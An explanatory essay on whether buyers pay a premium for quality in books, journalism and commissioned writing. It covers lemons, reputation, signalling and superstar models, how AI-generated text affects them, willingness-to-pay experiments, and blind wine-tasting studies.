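# Do Buyers Pay More for Quality? The Evidence from Writing and Media

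## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A quality premium is the extra price buyers pay for a better version of a product over a worse one. Many people expect good writing to earn one, because they think book buyers, newspaper subscribers and firms hiring copywriters will recognise good work and pay extra for it. Language models, AI systems that produce text on request, have lowered the cost of producing a book (Reimers and Waldfogel, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, 2026), which makes this expectation matter more. If quality reliably earns a premium, good authors have little to fear from the extra supply. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes a common version of this view, in which buyers will ignore generated books (books written wholly or largely by a language model) as low-quality "slop".

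The strong form of the claim is that buyers who can afford to pay more for quality reliably do so, in every market. In weaker forms, some buyers do so, in some markets, when they can tell good from bad. Hardly anyone would dispute the weakest form, since a single such buyer would make it true, but a working writer can't plan around it. Only something close to the strong form would justify predicting that good writing will keep its price however much cheap text appears.

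### Four links

The claim joins four statements, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. Buyers want quality.
2. They recognise it.
3. They pay more for it.
4. The money reaches the maker.

A reader planning a week in Lisbon might find two guidebooks in an online shop. The better one costs $18, and its author spent three months in the city, checked the opening hours and slept in the hotels. The other costs $9, and its author has never been there and put it together from old web pages.

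She may not want what the better book offers. If she plans to spend the week on the beach and needs only a map, the cheap book suits her just as well. Or she may badly want accuracy but be unable to judge it before buying. Both covers look professional and both sample chapters read smoothly, so she learns that the museum closes on Mondays only when she gets there and finds it shut. Or she may see which book is better but value the difference at $5, when the shop charges $9 more for it. Or she may recognize the better book and pay the full $18, but its author gets nothing extra because the publisher pays everyone the same flat fee.

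Buyers can reward quality without paying more for it. If a shop charges $12 for each of two books and a buyer chooses the better one, its author gains a sale but no premium. A buyer can also pay more for a book without judging its quality, because she assumes that the more expensive book must be better. A high price is therefore weak evidence that anybody judged the contents.

The last link is under particular strain in journalism. In *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone will finance reporting when AI platforms summarize the news without sending a matching number of readers to publishers. A reader might value the reporting behind a summary, and even pay for the AI service, while the newspaper receives nothing. Makers can also lose income through dilution, even where prices hold, because revenue per work falls when new works arrive faster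 than buyers' spending grows.

### What a buyer values and what a buyer can see

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a thing, whatever its price. If a reader would have paid $14 for a $9 book, her willingness to pay is $14 and the $5 she keeps is her consumer surplus, which economists add up over all buyers. A quality premium is a difference in market prices, so it can be smaller than the difference in what buyers are willing to pay. Even if every visitor to Lisbon valued the better of two guidebooks at $10 more than the worse one, competition among careful publishers could hold the price gap to a dollar or two.

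The claim concerns vertical quality, meaning differences on which all buyers would agree if they had full information. Correct opening hours, for example, are better than wrong ones for everybody who relies on them. Differences in taste would remain even among fully informed buyers. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), the economist Phillip Nelson observed that a brand with high utility for some consumers will have low utility for others. In his example, the makers of an esoteric, high-priced soup advertise in the *New Yorker*, and Campbell's advertises in *Good Housekeeping*. A price gap between a literary novel and a thriller may likewise reflect two audiences with different budgets, and not show which book is better. Writing mixes vertical quality with taste. Accuracy is nearly all vertical and clarity mostly so, but even informed readers would probably never agree about a novel's humour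 or pace.

Nelson also distinguished what he called search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before purchase, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which she discovers only afterwards, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. If an experience quality disappoints her, her main recourse is to stop buying the brand. That works better for tuna than for a guidebook to a city she will visit once, though she can still avoid other titles in the series.

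*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. Car repair is a standard case. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine when the car needs only an adjustment, the car runs, and the customer cannot tell that she bought more than she needed (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

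A novel is mainly an experience good. The buyer can check its genre, length and first pages beforehand, but has to read it to learn the rest. Capozza and colleagues class news articles as experience goods, while Flew and Stepnik (2024), in *The Value of News*, call news a credence good as well, which seems the better description for accuracy. A reader who finishes a report on a city budget knows whether it was clear and held her interest, but unless she repeats the reporting herself, she doesn't know whether the figures are right or what the journalist left out. Flew and Stepnik add that this makes it hard to tell how willing people are to pay for news, especially because so much of it is free.

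Investment advice is close to a pure credence good. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, point out that most of it concerns long-term problems such as retirement saving, so evidence about its quality comes in slowly. The right portfolio also depends on personal risks, such as losing a job, that even the adviser may not see. A client whose fund falls may have had good advice and bad luck, and she never sees how the portfolio she would have chosen on her own would have done. Reuter and Schoar warn that if clients cannot tell good advice from bad, better advisers might not be rewarded for their quality. Sellers of experience and credence goods sometimes overcome this problem with a costly signal, an action that shows quality because it costs good sellers less than bad ones. A money-back guarantee is an example, because a seller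 of bad goods would have to honour it more often.

### Three measures of quality

To test the claim, a researcher needs a measure of quality that is independent of what buyers pay. Some researchers rely on the judgment of experts, whether critics, prize juries, scholars or testing laboratories. Others average buyers' ratings or infer quality from how many people buy, read or rate a work.

Usage data is easy to collect but can mislead on this question. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as "whatever induces people to buy books", and because they lack sales figures, they mainly count each book's Amazon ratings. The definition suits their purpose of estimating how much consumers gain from new titles. It would be circular as a test of whether buyers reward quality, because it counts anything that makes people buy as quality. The revised paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*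 (2026), replaces "quality" with "usage" in its title. Clicks on news stories can also mislead because, as Capozza and colleagues note, people click in the moment on stories that do not serve them in the long run. An outlet could therefore follow its readers' clicks closely and still give them news that leaves them worse off.

A star rating measures satisfaction, which depends on who chose to buy. *Reading into reviews*, in University of Chicago Magazine, describes how Amanda Sharkey and Balázs Kovács studied reviews of 64 books on Goodreads, a website where readers post ratings. Half the books had won an award and half had only been shortlisted. Winning made a book more popular but brought it more bad reviews, even though the text was the same. According to Chicago Booth, Sharkey's business school, the negative effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the shift in readers' tastes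 and the rise in popularity. *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination* (Lagios, 2021) similarly argues that readers treat the Goncourt, a French literary prize, as a sign of quality and end up with books too far from their tastes.

Ratings can mislead even where taste plays little part. In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein compared average user ratings for 1,272 products with scores from the testing magazine *Consumer Reports*. The two did not converge, and more expensive products tended to have higher ratings. A study that used ratings to measure quality might therefore find that price rises with quality when only the ratings had risen with price. An average also hides disagreement among readers. A novel that half its readers give five stars and half give one scores three, the same as a novel that everyone finds passable. Researchers at Aarhus University,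 who analysed about 9,000 American novels, argue that books in the middle of the Goodreads scale may well have great literary value.

Expert judgement avoids the problem of self-selected customers, but jurors have their own tastes, which ordinary buyers may not share. Even so, Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* reports that scholars, teachers and readers were far more likely overall to take up shortlisted novels than novels without a nomination, although scholars and Goodreads readers have almost entirely ignored some finalists and even some winners. Expert and popular measures also overlap. In *Prestige, Pleasure, and the Data of Cultural Preference*, the critic James F. English describes how literary prestige shifted from resting on reviews and prizes to a mixed system that includes ratings, rankings and algorithmic predictions.

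### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Asking people what they would pay is unreliable. They don't have to pay the amount they name, and someone who suspects that her answer will affect the real price has a reason to understate what she would pay. A real offer at a fixed price avoids both problems but yields little information. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012) note in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* that a person who buys at $2 might have been willing to pay $2.01 or $20.

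An incentive-compatible payment test is an experiment in which stating one's true willingness to pay is the best strategy. The usual form is the procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Suppose the good is the final chapter of a story:

1. The reader states the most she would pay, and she says $3.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say between $0 and $6.
3. If the price is $3 or less, she gets the chapter and pays the price drawn, which may be well below $3.
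4. If the price is above $3, she gets nothing and pays nothing.

Her bid settles whether she buys. It has no influence on what she pays, and so she cannot get a bargain by bidding low. Suppose the chapter really is worth $3 to her. Her gain or loss under three possible bids is then:

| Price drawn | She bids $2 | She bids $3 | She bids $4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.50 | gains $1.50 | gains $1.50 | gains $1.50 |
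| $2.40 | no purchase, $0 | gains $0.60 | gains $0.60 |
| $3.60 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 | loses $0.60 |
| $5.00 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 |

Bidding $4 instead of $3 changes the outcome only when the price falls between $3 and $4, and then she buys at a loss. Bidding $2 changes it only when the price falls between $2 and $3, and then she misses a purchase she would have wanted. More generally, if the chapter is worth *v* to her and the price is *p*, she gains *v* − *p* by buying, so she wants to buy when *p* is below *v* and not when it is above. A bid of exactly *v* produces that result at every price, and no other bid can do better. Economists call such a bid a dominant strategy.

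The idea predates its name, and its first known trial was a sale of literature. According to Berry and colleagues, Goethe wanted to know in 1797 what his poem *Hermann and Dorothea* was worth to the publisher Friedrich Vieweg, so he invited Vieweg to bid against a price in a sealed envelope. Goethe's lawyer told Vieweg the price, which ruined the test. The *Pre-analysis Plan* for a recent experiment, "AI vs. Human Writing", applies the modern version to fiction. The experimenters stop participants about two thirds of the way through a short story. They ask how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up to read on, and how many minutes of transcription work, from zero to six, they would do to read on. A random draw then sets a price in money or in time.

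The procedure has known weaknesses. The penalty for a careless bid is small. If prices are spread evenly from $0 to $6, a reader whose bid is 50 cents off her true value loses about two cents on average. The proof also assumes that she cares only about the good and the money. If she would be disappointed to lose the draw, truthful bidding may no longer be best. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* also notes growing experimental evidence that people's stated values shift with the distribution of possible prices. A difference in bids between two groups who faced the same range of prices is therefore safer evidence than the dollar figure itself.

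### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show what must be true of buyers, sellers and information for a premium to arise, but not whether the market for crime novels meets those conditions. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing only the text or the label, but they usually involve small sums and unusual surroundings. Surveys collect stated preferences (what people say they would choose or pay) and the reasons people give for them. Sales records contain revealed preferences (what people did choose and pay). Their weakness is that more expensive books tend to differ from cheaper ones in many ways at once, including the author's fame and the advertising budget. Sales records also tend to show only what the buyer paid, so finding out how much of the price the writer received requires contracts, royalty statements or earnings data.

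## What economic theory says about when quality earns a premium

### Quality that buyers can see

In the simplest case, every buyer can judge each version of a product before she pays. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, gave this case its standard model. Each buyer takes one copy or none. She values quality at a constant rate of *t* dollars per point, so a version of quality *q* is worth *t* × *q* to her, and buyers differ only in *t*. If a good version has quality *qH* and price *pH*, and a cheap one has quality *qL* and price *pL*, she chooses the good one when it leaves her at least as well off after paying:

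*t* × *qH* − *pH* ≥ *t* × *qL* − *pL*

This is the same as *t*(*qH* − *qL*) ≥ *pH* − *pL*. The left side is the most she will pay on top of the lower price to get the better version.

Suppose a reader with *t* = 2 can buy a book of quality 10 or read free text of quality 4 on the same subject. She will pay up to $12 for the book. If the free text improves to quality 8, she will pay at most $4, even though neither the book nor how much she values quality has changed. The author can charge only for the difference in quality between the book and the free text.

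Mussa and Rosen expected similar results if the value of quality varied with income, so *t* can stand for a buyer's wealth as well as her taste. Suppose a publisher asks $6 for the book, which has quality 10. If free text has quality 4, every reader whose *t* is at least 1 will pay. If free text improves to 8, only readers whose *t* is at least 3 will. The publisher still earns a premium, but on fewer sales, to the readers who are richest or care most about quality. If free text reaches 10, nobody will pay, however rich. The author can also use the new tools herself. If they raise her book to quality 14 while free text is at 8, a reader with *t* = 2 will pay up to $12, as she would have for the original book when free text was at 4.

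These figures are upper limits on the quality premium. In the model, better copies cost more to make, and free entry pushes the price of each version down to its cost. If the better version costs $5 more to make, the premium is $5, and a reader who would have paid $12 more keeps the other $7 as consumer surplus. The cost assumption fits commissioned writing, where every piece takes new work, but it fits books less well because nearly all of a book's cost comes before the first copy.

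A seller without competitors can charge more for its good version by making its cheap version worse. Suppose it sells versions of quality 4 and 10 to casual readers, who value each unit of quality at $1 (*t* = 1), and keen readers, who value it at $2 (*t* = 2). A casual reader pays at most $4 for the cheap version. At that price, the cheap version would give a keen reader a surplus of $4, so the seller can charge her at most $16 for the good version, which she values at $20. If the seller cuts the cheap version to quality 2 and its price to $2, the keen reader's surplus from it falls to $2, and the price of the good version can rise to $18.

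A publisher can't degrade text that other people give away. Free text of quality 8 gives the keen reader a surplus of $16, so the publisher can charge her at most $4, however much it degrades its own cheap edition.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Buyers who can't tell good from bad before paying won't pay more for the good. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what follows in the market for used cars. Owners know whether their car is a "lemon", or bad car, but buyers know only the average quality, so good and bad cars sell at one price. In the paper's main example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Yet at any price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which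 buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys at any price.

Suppose instead that a shop sells works worth $12 and works worth $2, that buyers can't tell them apart, and that a good work costs its author $8. If 70% are good, a buyer will offer the average value, 0.7 × $12 + 0.3 × $2 = $9. Good authors cover their costs but earn no quality premium, because bad works also sell for $9. If only half the works are good, the offer falls to $7, good authors stop writing, and buyers soon learn to offer $2. The same happens whenever the share of good works is below 60%, because the offer is then less than $8. A shop with 70 good works and 30 bad ones would fall below that share if it added 17 more bad ones.

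In this model, as Akerlof put it, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers, because each good work raises average quality and each bad one lowers it. Someone who uploads careless generated guidebooks therefore reduces what careful authors earn, even without copying their work.

When buyers can't see quality, better generated text helps good authors stay in business, the opposite of its effect when quality is visible. If the weaker works are worth $7 instead of $2, buyers who face an even mix will offer $9.50, and good authors will stay in business until their share falls below a fifth. They still earn no premium, and the result assumes that buyers can't get the $7 text free elsewhere. If they can, and can recognize its quality, they will pay a shop only for the chance of getting something better.

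Akerlof named several institutions that keep such markets from collapsing, such as guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Buyers know what to expect from a brand name. He observed that chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities, where most customers are travellers who don't know which diner is good. Someone visiting Lisbon for the first time can similarly rely on a familiar guidebook series.

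Sellers can also solve the problem by proving their quality. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. Suppose three authors have works worth $12, $7 and $2, and each can prove her work's value at no cost. Without proof, each would get the average, $7. The best author proves hers and gets $12, which leaves an average of $4.50 for the others, so the second proves hers too. Buyers then conclude that the remaining author's work is worth $2. The argument holds only if proof is cheap and hard to fake. A sample chapter comes close to proving the quality of the prose, but it does little to show whether a reporter's sources exist.

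### What it costs to keep a good name honest

A brand name protects buyers only if its owner would lose by abusing it. A publisher known for careful guidebooks could sell a careless one at the usual price and keep the savings. One remedy is to pay sellers enough that they have something to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace this idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metal.

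Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how much a seller must stand to lose by cheating. He published a later version in 1983 as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. Let a good work cost *cH* to make and a bad one *cL*. Let *p* be the price of work that buyers believe is good, and *r* the interest that money earns in the time buyers take to discover a cheat.

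1. An honest seller earns *p* − *cH* now and in every later period. That stream is worth (*p* − *cH*)(1 + *r*)/*r* today.
2. A cheat earns *p* − *cL* once. Buyers then find out and the seller leaves the market.
3. Honesty pays if (*p* − *cH*)(1 + *r*)/*r* ≥ *p* − *cL*.
4. Multiplying both sides by *r* and collecting terms gives *p* ≥ *cH* + *r*(*cH* − *cL*).

The price must therefore exceed the cost of good work by at least *r*(*cH* − *cL*). Shapiro calls this margin a premium, but it is only part of the quality premium, which also includes the cost difference between good and bad work.

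With *r* = 0.1, *cH* = $10 and *cL* = $6, the margin is $0.40, so the lowest price that keeps sellers honest is $10.40. At that price, an honest seller's present and future profits are worth $4.40, the same amount a seller would earn by cheating. If a language model reduces the cost of low-quality work to zero, so that *cL* = 0, the margin rises to $1.00 because cheating now saves the full $10.

Shapiro also allowed for buyers missing some of the bad work. If they notice it with probability *d*, then *r*/*d* replaces *r*. The last row below makes this substitution. The row above it assumes that honest authors also use the new tools and cut their own costs to $3.

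| Cost of good work | Cost of bad work | Buyers notice bad work | Margin over cost | Lowest honest price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $6 | always | $0.40 | $10.40 |
| $10 | $0 | always | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| $3 | $0 | always | $0.30 | $3.30 |
| $10 | $0 | 1 time in 10 | $10.00 | $20.00 |

The margin depends heavily on how quickly buyers discover poor quality. At 5% interest a year, a daily newspaper whose readers spot sloppy work the next morning has an *r* of about 0.0001. A novelist whose readers can punish her only when her next book comes out two years later has an *r* of about 0.1. For a credence good, such as the accuracy of a budget report that no reader will check, *d* is close to zero. The margin grows without limit as *d* approaches zero, so reputation can't support quality at any price buyers would pay.

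In Shapiro's model, newcomers don't compete these margins away, because a newcomer has no reputation and must sell her first work at the price of bad work. If bad work costs $6 to produce and good work costs $10, she loses $4 on that sale. Her later margins of $0.40 a period are worth exactly $4 in total, so over her career she earns only a normal return. If bad text costs nothing to produce, she has to give her first work away and loses all $10. Cheap text therefore makes it harder for a writer to start and makes an established reputation more valuable, provided that buyers still pay the higher price.

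In Klein and Leffler's model, firms compete by spending their margins on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. A buyer who sees the spending can infer that the firm expects to be paid well for a long time, and that it therefore has a reason not to cheat her.

This mechanism needs strong conditions. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers immediately tell one another about a cheat and that the cheat can't return under a new name, so their model is a poor guide to anonymous sellers with disposable pen names. If everyone knows when a firm will close, its incentive to maintain quality disappears. Buyers foresee that the firm will cheat in its last period and pay only for minimum quality then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Even when reputation works, it rewards quality only after a delay. In *Consumer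 Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro showed that if sellers set their quality once and for all, any quality level that buyers correctly expect is lower than the level sellers would choose if buyers could observe quality before buying.

Klein and Leffler add that the price needed to keep sellers honest may be more than the extra quality is worth to buyers. In that case, nobody makes the better product. They think this is more likely when buyers can easily use more of the cheap version instead, and less likely for medicines.

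Cheap text lowers the amount a reader will add for better work and raises the price gap that honest work needs. The reader with *t* = 2 would add $12 to get from quality 4 to quality 10, and when the lower version cost $6, honest work needed a gap of only $4.40. If text of quality 8 is free, she will add no more than $4, and honest work needs a gap of $11. Of that $11, $10 is the cost of writing and $1 is the extra needed because quality is hidden. Hidden quality therefore changes the decision only for buyers who would add between $10 and $11. A reader who would add $10.50, for example, would buy the better version if she could see its quality, but not if she had to rely on the author's name.

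### Signals that bad sellers cannot afford

Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how buyers can learn about quality from an action that has nothing to do with the product. Employers in his model can't see ability, but they can see education, which takes able people less effort. If employers require enough schooling, only able people find it worth getting, so employers can safely pay graduates more even if the schooling taught them nothing useful.

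Suppose a magazine would pay $500 for an article by a good writer and $200 for one by a weak writer. A well-researched pitch takes the good writer $100 worth of time and the weak one $400 worth. Sending it raises the fee by $300, so the good writer would gain $200 and the weak one would lose $100. Only good writers therefore send such pitches, and the editor can trust them. Now suppose a language model can write an equally impressive pitch for $5. Everybody sends one, so the editor can't use pitches to tell good writers from weak ones and, as in Akerlof's market, offers everyone the same fee. The premium disappears even though the good writer is as skilled as before and the editor still wants good articles. It can return if editors rely instead on something that still costs weak writers more, such as offering a refund if the fact-checker finds errors.

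A high price can itself signal quality. According to *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991), a high price reduces sales, which hurts sellers of low-quality products most because their products are cheap to make and they lose more profit on each missed sale. Suppose a seller would have 100 customers at $6 and 40 at $12. If good work costs $5 a copy, its seller makes $100 at the low price and $280 at the high one. If bad work costs $1 a copy, its seller makes $500 at the low price and $440 at the high one, so she has no reason to charge the high price. As more buyers learn the product's quality for themselves, the good seller needs the signal less and lowers her price.

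A high price is a weak signal of quality for digital books because the signal depends on the cost of each additional copy. Another copy of any e-book costs almost nothing, so sellers of good and bad e-books lose the same amount when they lose a sale. In the example, both would make $600 at the low price and $480 at the high one. A high fee for commissioned writing could still signal quality, because a good writer spends hours on each piece and a bad one using a language model spends hardly any time.

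### More copies at the same price

Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why the best performers can earn far more than those who are almost as good. People prefer the best because several mediocre performances don't add up to an outstanding one, and one performer can serve a huge audience with little more effort than a small one. When demand grows, a surgeon must turn patients away or raise her fee because she can only operate on one at a time, but a novelist's publisher can print more copies.

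Suppose two novels both sell for $12 and earn their authors $1.20 a copy. If 100,000 people each buy the one they think is better, and 80% choose the first, its author earns $96,000 and the other author earns $24,000. The first author earns four times as much, even though the quality premium is zero.

By Rosen's reasoning, generated novels gain no advantage from being cheap to copy, because printed novels and e-books already are. A novel that costs nothing to write can sell for less, but a reader who will spend ten hours with a book may care more about those hours than about $12. If most readers still find the best human novels even slightly better, the authors of those novels can keep most of their sales while authors in the middle lose theirs. If readers come to prefer a generated novel, the same mechanism will make it outsell them all. Both outcomes depend on readers being able to find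 out which book is best, which is harder when there are many more new titles.

### Paying to be seen paying

Buyers sometimes pay a premium for a product that is no better. Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people buy expensive things to display their wealth. In *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (1996), Laurie Bagwell and Douglas Bernheim worked out when a luxury brand can sell for more than a budget brand that is just as good.

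Buyers may pay more for a product that is no better if owning it shows that they are rich. Suppose two editions of a book have the same text, paper and binding, and each costs $10 to make. The plain edition sells for $10 and the luxury edition, which differs only in a recognisable label, sells for $110. Any buyer gains 100 units of satisfaction from being taken for rich. Giving up the extra $100 takes away 40 units from a rich buyer and 200 from a poorer one, so only the rich buy the luxury edition, and it identifies them as rich. Bagwell and Bernheim found that such premiums don't ordinarily arise if richer people are always more willing than poorer people to spend on greater quantity or quality, because the rich can then display their wealth by buying more or better goods. The premiums can arise when that condition fails.

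Better free text doesn't affect this premium, because it depends on having an audience, not on a difference in the text. A signed first edition on a shelf can impress visitors in a way that an e-book on a phone can't. Buyers might come to pay for a label certifying human authorship for the same reason.

### News with no price

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models a market where news is free to readers and funded by advertising. Producers choose how much true and how much false news to make, and their revenue is proportional to the time readers spend with them. A share ω of readers can tell true news from false without effort and ignore the false, while the rest can't tell the difference. A false story costs a fraction θ of what a true one costs to produce.

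A true story attracts both readers who can tell true news from false and readers who can't, while a false story attracts only those who can't. Let ω be the share of readers who can tell, and θ the cost of a false story as a fraction of the cost of a true one. If both groups value news equally and everybody is publishing the truth, a false story earns 1 − ω times the revenue of a true one. Lying is unprofitable when 1 − ω is less than θ, or equivalently when ω + θ is more than 1. If 60% of readers can tell and false stories cost half as much, the sum is 1.1, and producers make only true news.

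If AI cuts the relative cost of a false story to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.8 and false news enters. Its share of new stories is then

1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how strongly reading time grows with the supply of news. At σ = 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their charts, the share is 86%. It stops short of 100% because true stories become scarce, and the readers who want them give all their time to the few that remain. If the share of discerning readers rose from 60% to 80%, false news would disappear again.

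AI also affects the supply of true news. If the share of reading time that goes through AI summaries and other intermediaries rises from 20% to 40%, the share that producers keep falls from 80% to 60%. With the numbers used in those charts, the flow of new true stories at first falls by a quarter. AI also lowers the cost of gathering news, but it spreads each discovery so fast that being first is worth less, so greater efficiency could either raise or lower the supply. In the model, a large enough fall can become permanent because reporters need existing knowledge to produce more. The errors that current systems make limit the fall, since they give readers a reason to check the source.

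Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suspect that AI will help liars more than it helps readers catch them, but they call the question open. Holding producers accountable for false stories would raise the cost of lying and reverse the result. Reputation might also reverse it, but their model leaves out both reputation and subscriptions. They acknowledge that reputation could matter, and cite field evidence from Campante and colleagues that worry about AI misinformation raises demand for the most trusted outlets. The model therefore fits free news from sources that readers soon forget, and is little help in predicting what a subscriber would pay for a paper she trusts.

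Li (2024) argues that AI won't replace all human creators, even at its theoretical limit. The argument draws on a result by Sanford Grossman and Stiglitz that a financial market can't be perfectly informed, because nobody would then have a reason to pay for information. By analogy, if AI supplied all the content people need at low cost, no human would spend effort on making more. Even if Li is right, very few human creators might remain, and the argument doesn't by itself show that they would be well paid.

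### When generated work crowds a platform

Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu modelled a platform on which AI lets beginners publish alongside professionals, and varied the quality of the AI from poor to expert. The University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* reports that middling AI content harms both consumers and professionals in the model. There is so much of it that it clogs the recommendation system, so people have more trouble finding work worth their time.

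Good work can become harder to find even if the amount of it doesn't fall. If one item in five is good, a reader who tries five at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one good one. If a flood of poor work cuts the proportion to one in twenty, her chance falls to 23%, and professionals lose readers who would have liked their work but never saw it.

The result reverses if AI content becomes good enough. Consumers then gain from it directly, and professionals can gain by using the same tools to improve work that was already good. Labels also help, because people who can recognise professional work can go straight to it. Zou said the problem would not exist if consumers could clearly identify such work. In the model, then, buyers still want quality, and the damage occurs at the second link of the claim, recognition.

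*After One-Click Video* (2026) simulates a platform for one year, varying only how much creators produce. At the past level of output, the platform stays stable. Above three to five times that level, its recommendations no longer pick out good content, and users and advertising revenue decline. The recommendations rely on people's attention to identify good content, and attention doesn't grow with output. The threshold comes from a simple simulation and isn't a forecast for any real website, but the reasoning applies to books as much as to video, since somebody has to read a new novel before anyone can recommend it.

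Much depends on how good AI-generated work is, and modellers disagree about what to assume. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), AI content always costs less than human work but can be either worse or better. In Goldberg and Lam's (2025) search model, AI's cost and quality advantages together determine how crowded the market becomes and how much human work AI displaces.

Mussa and Rosen's condition also applies to sellers of AI-generated text. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators at the same price, though one is better, and sells AI-generated content separately. Customers already have general-purpose AI elsewhere, so the platform's version can earn lasting revenue only if it is better, which requires training on the creators' work. The better creator's work improves the AI more, but she can't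 charge more than the other creator. Payment for training data would give her some return on that contribution, but as more creators agree to share their work in exchange for payment, the AI product that competes with them improves.

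## Blind tests of whether buyers can recognise quality

Much of the theory depends on whether buyers can tell good work from bad. A blind test checks this by hiding the price, the brand or other people's opinions and recording which version people like. Wine suits such tests because its prices vary widely, its label is easy to hide and a sample takes a minute to taste, whereas a novel can take ten hours to read.

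### Wine with the price hidden

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 17 blind tastings in the United States, in which 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the server knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

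About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. The researchers fitted a line for each group:

rating = *a* + *b* × ln(price)

The logarithm makes a rise from $5 to $10 count as much as one from $50 to $100. For untrained tasters *b* was −0.048, and a slope that far from zero would arise by chance about 1 time in 80 if price made no difference. For trained tasters *b* was +0.090, which chance would produce about 1 time in 10. The two lines predict these ratings:

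| Price of the bottle | Untrained tasters | Trained tasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $50 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

On a 100-point scale, a tenfold rise in price lowers an untrained taster's rating by about four points and raises a trained taster's by about seven. Both effects are small. Every figure in the table is nearer to "Okay" than to "Good", and price and training together explained only half a percent of the variation in ratings. The result for trained tasters is also uncertain. Goldstein and colleagues described the relationship between price and enjoyment for this group as positive in a draft circulated in April 2008, but only as non-negative in the published paper.

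The study provides little evidence about expensive wine, because only about a tenth of the ratings were for bottles costing more than $15. When the researchers dropped the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample, leaving wines between $6 and $15, the slopes were steeper, at −0.182 for untrained tasters and +0.239 for trained ones, so extreme prices don't explain the result.

In a later study, Ashton (2014) had members of a wine club taste six wines and also found no positive link between price and enjoyment, according to *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021).

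### Why drinkers might not prefer the dearer bottle

A drinker may fail to prefer the more expensive wine because a higher price doesn't mean higher quality, because her tastes differ from those of the people who pay the high price, or because she can't tell the wines apart. The reason matters to a seller of good work, who can still make money from an improvement that only some people like, but not from one that nobody can detect once the label is gone.

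Roman Weil tested whether people could tell wines apart, in experiments that Goldstein and colleagues describe. He gave tasters three glasses, two of which held the same wine, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Tasters were right 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, and 40% when they were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings from the same year. In both cases, one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other.

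If a share *s* of tasters can tell the difference and the rest guess with a one-in-three chance of being right, the share of correct answers is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3. A score of 41% then means that about 12% of tasters could tell the difference, and a score of 40% means that 10% could.

Weil also found that tasters who picked the right glass were about as likely to prefer the worse wine as the better one. This is weaker evidence about taste than it seems, because about seven in ten of them would have picked the right glass by luck. Even if everyone who could tell the wines apart had preferred the better one, only about 63% of the tasters who picked correctly would have preferred it.

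Werner and colleagues found better evidence that people can notice a difference without valuing it. At a public event at the University of Basel, 140 visitors tasted three Italian reds that cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs. The critic James Suckling had given the two more expensive wines 94 and 98 points out of 100. Visitors rated these two wines more intense even when they didn't see the prices, but they didn't find them more pleasant. The negative slope among Goldstein's untrained tasters suggests something similar, since people who detected nothing would have produced a slope of about zero.

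The trained tasters' ratings suggest that price is at least weakly related to a wine's flavour, but which flavours are better may still be a matter of taste. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that a high score from the critic Robert Parker raises the price of a Bordeaux. If wine courses teach the standards that critics use, trained tasters will agree with prices partly because critics influence both. So these experiments don't show that ordinary drinkers can't recognise vertical quality, since much of what they would pay for in an expensive bottle may not be vertical quality.

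Wine may also be unusual. Tellis and Wernerfelt reviewed about 1,200 product markets and found that prices rose with quality ratings in most of them, though the strength of the link varied widely.

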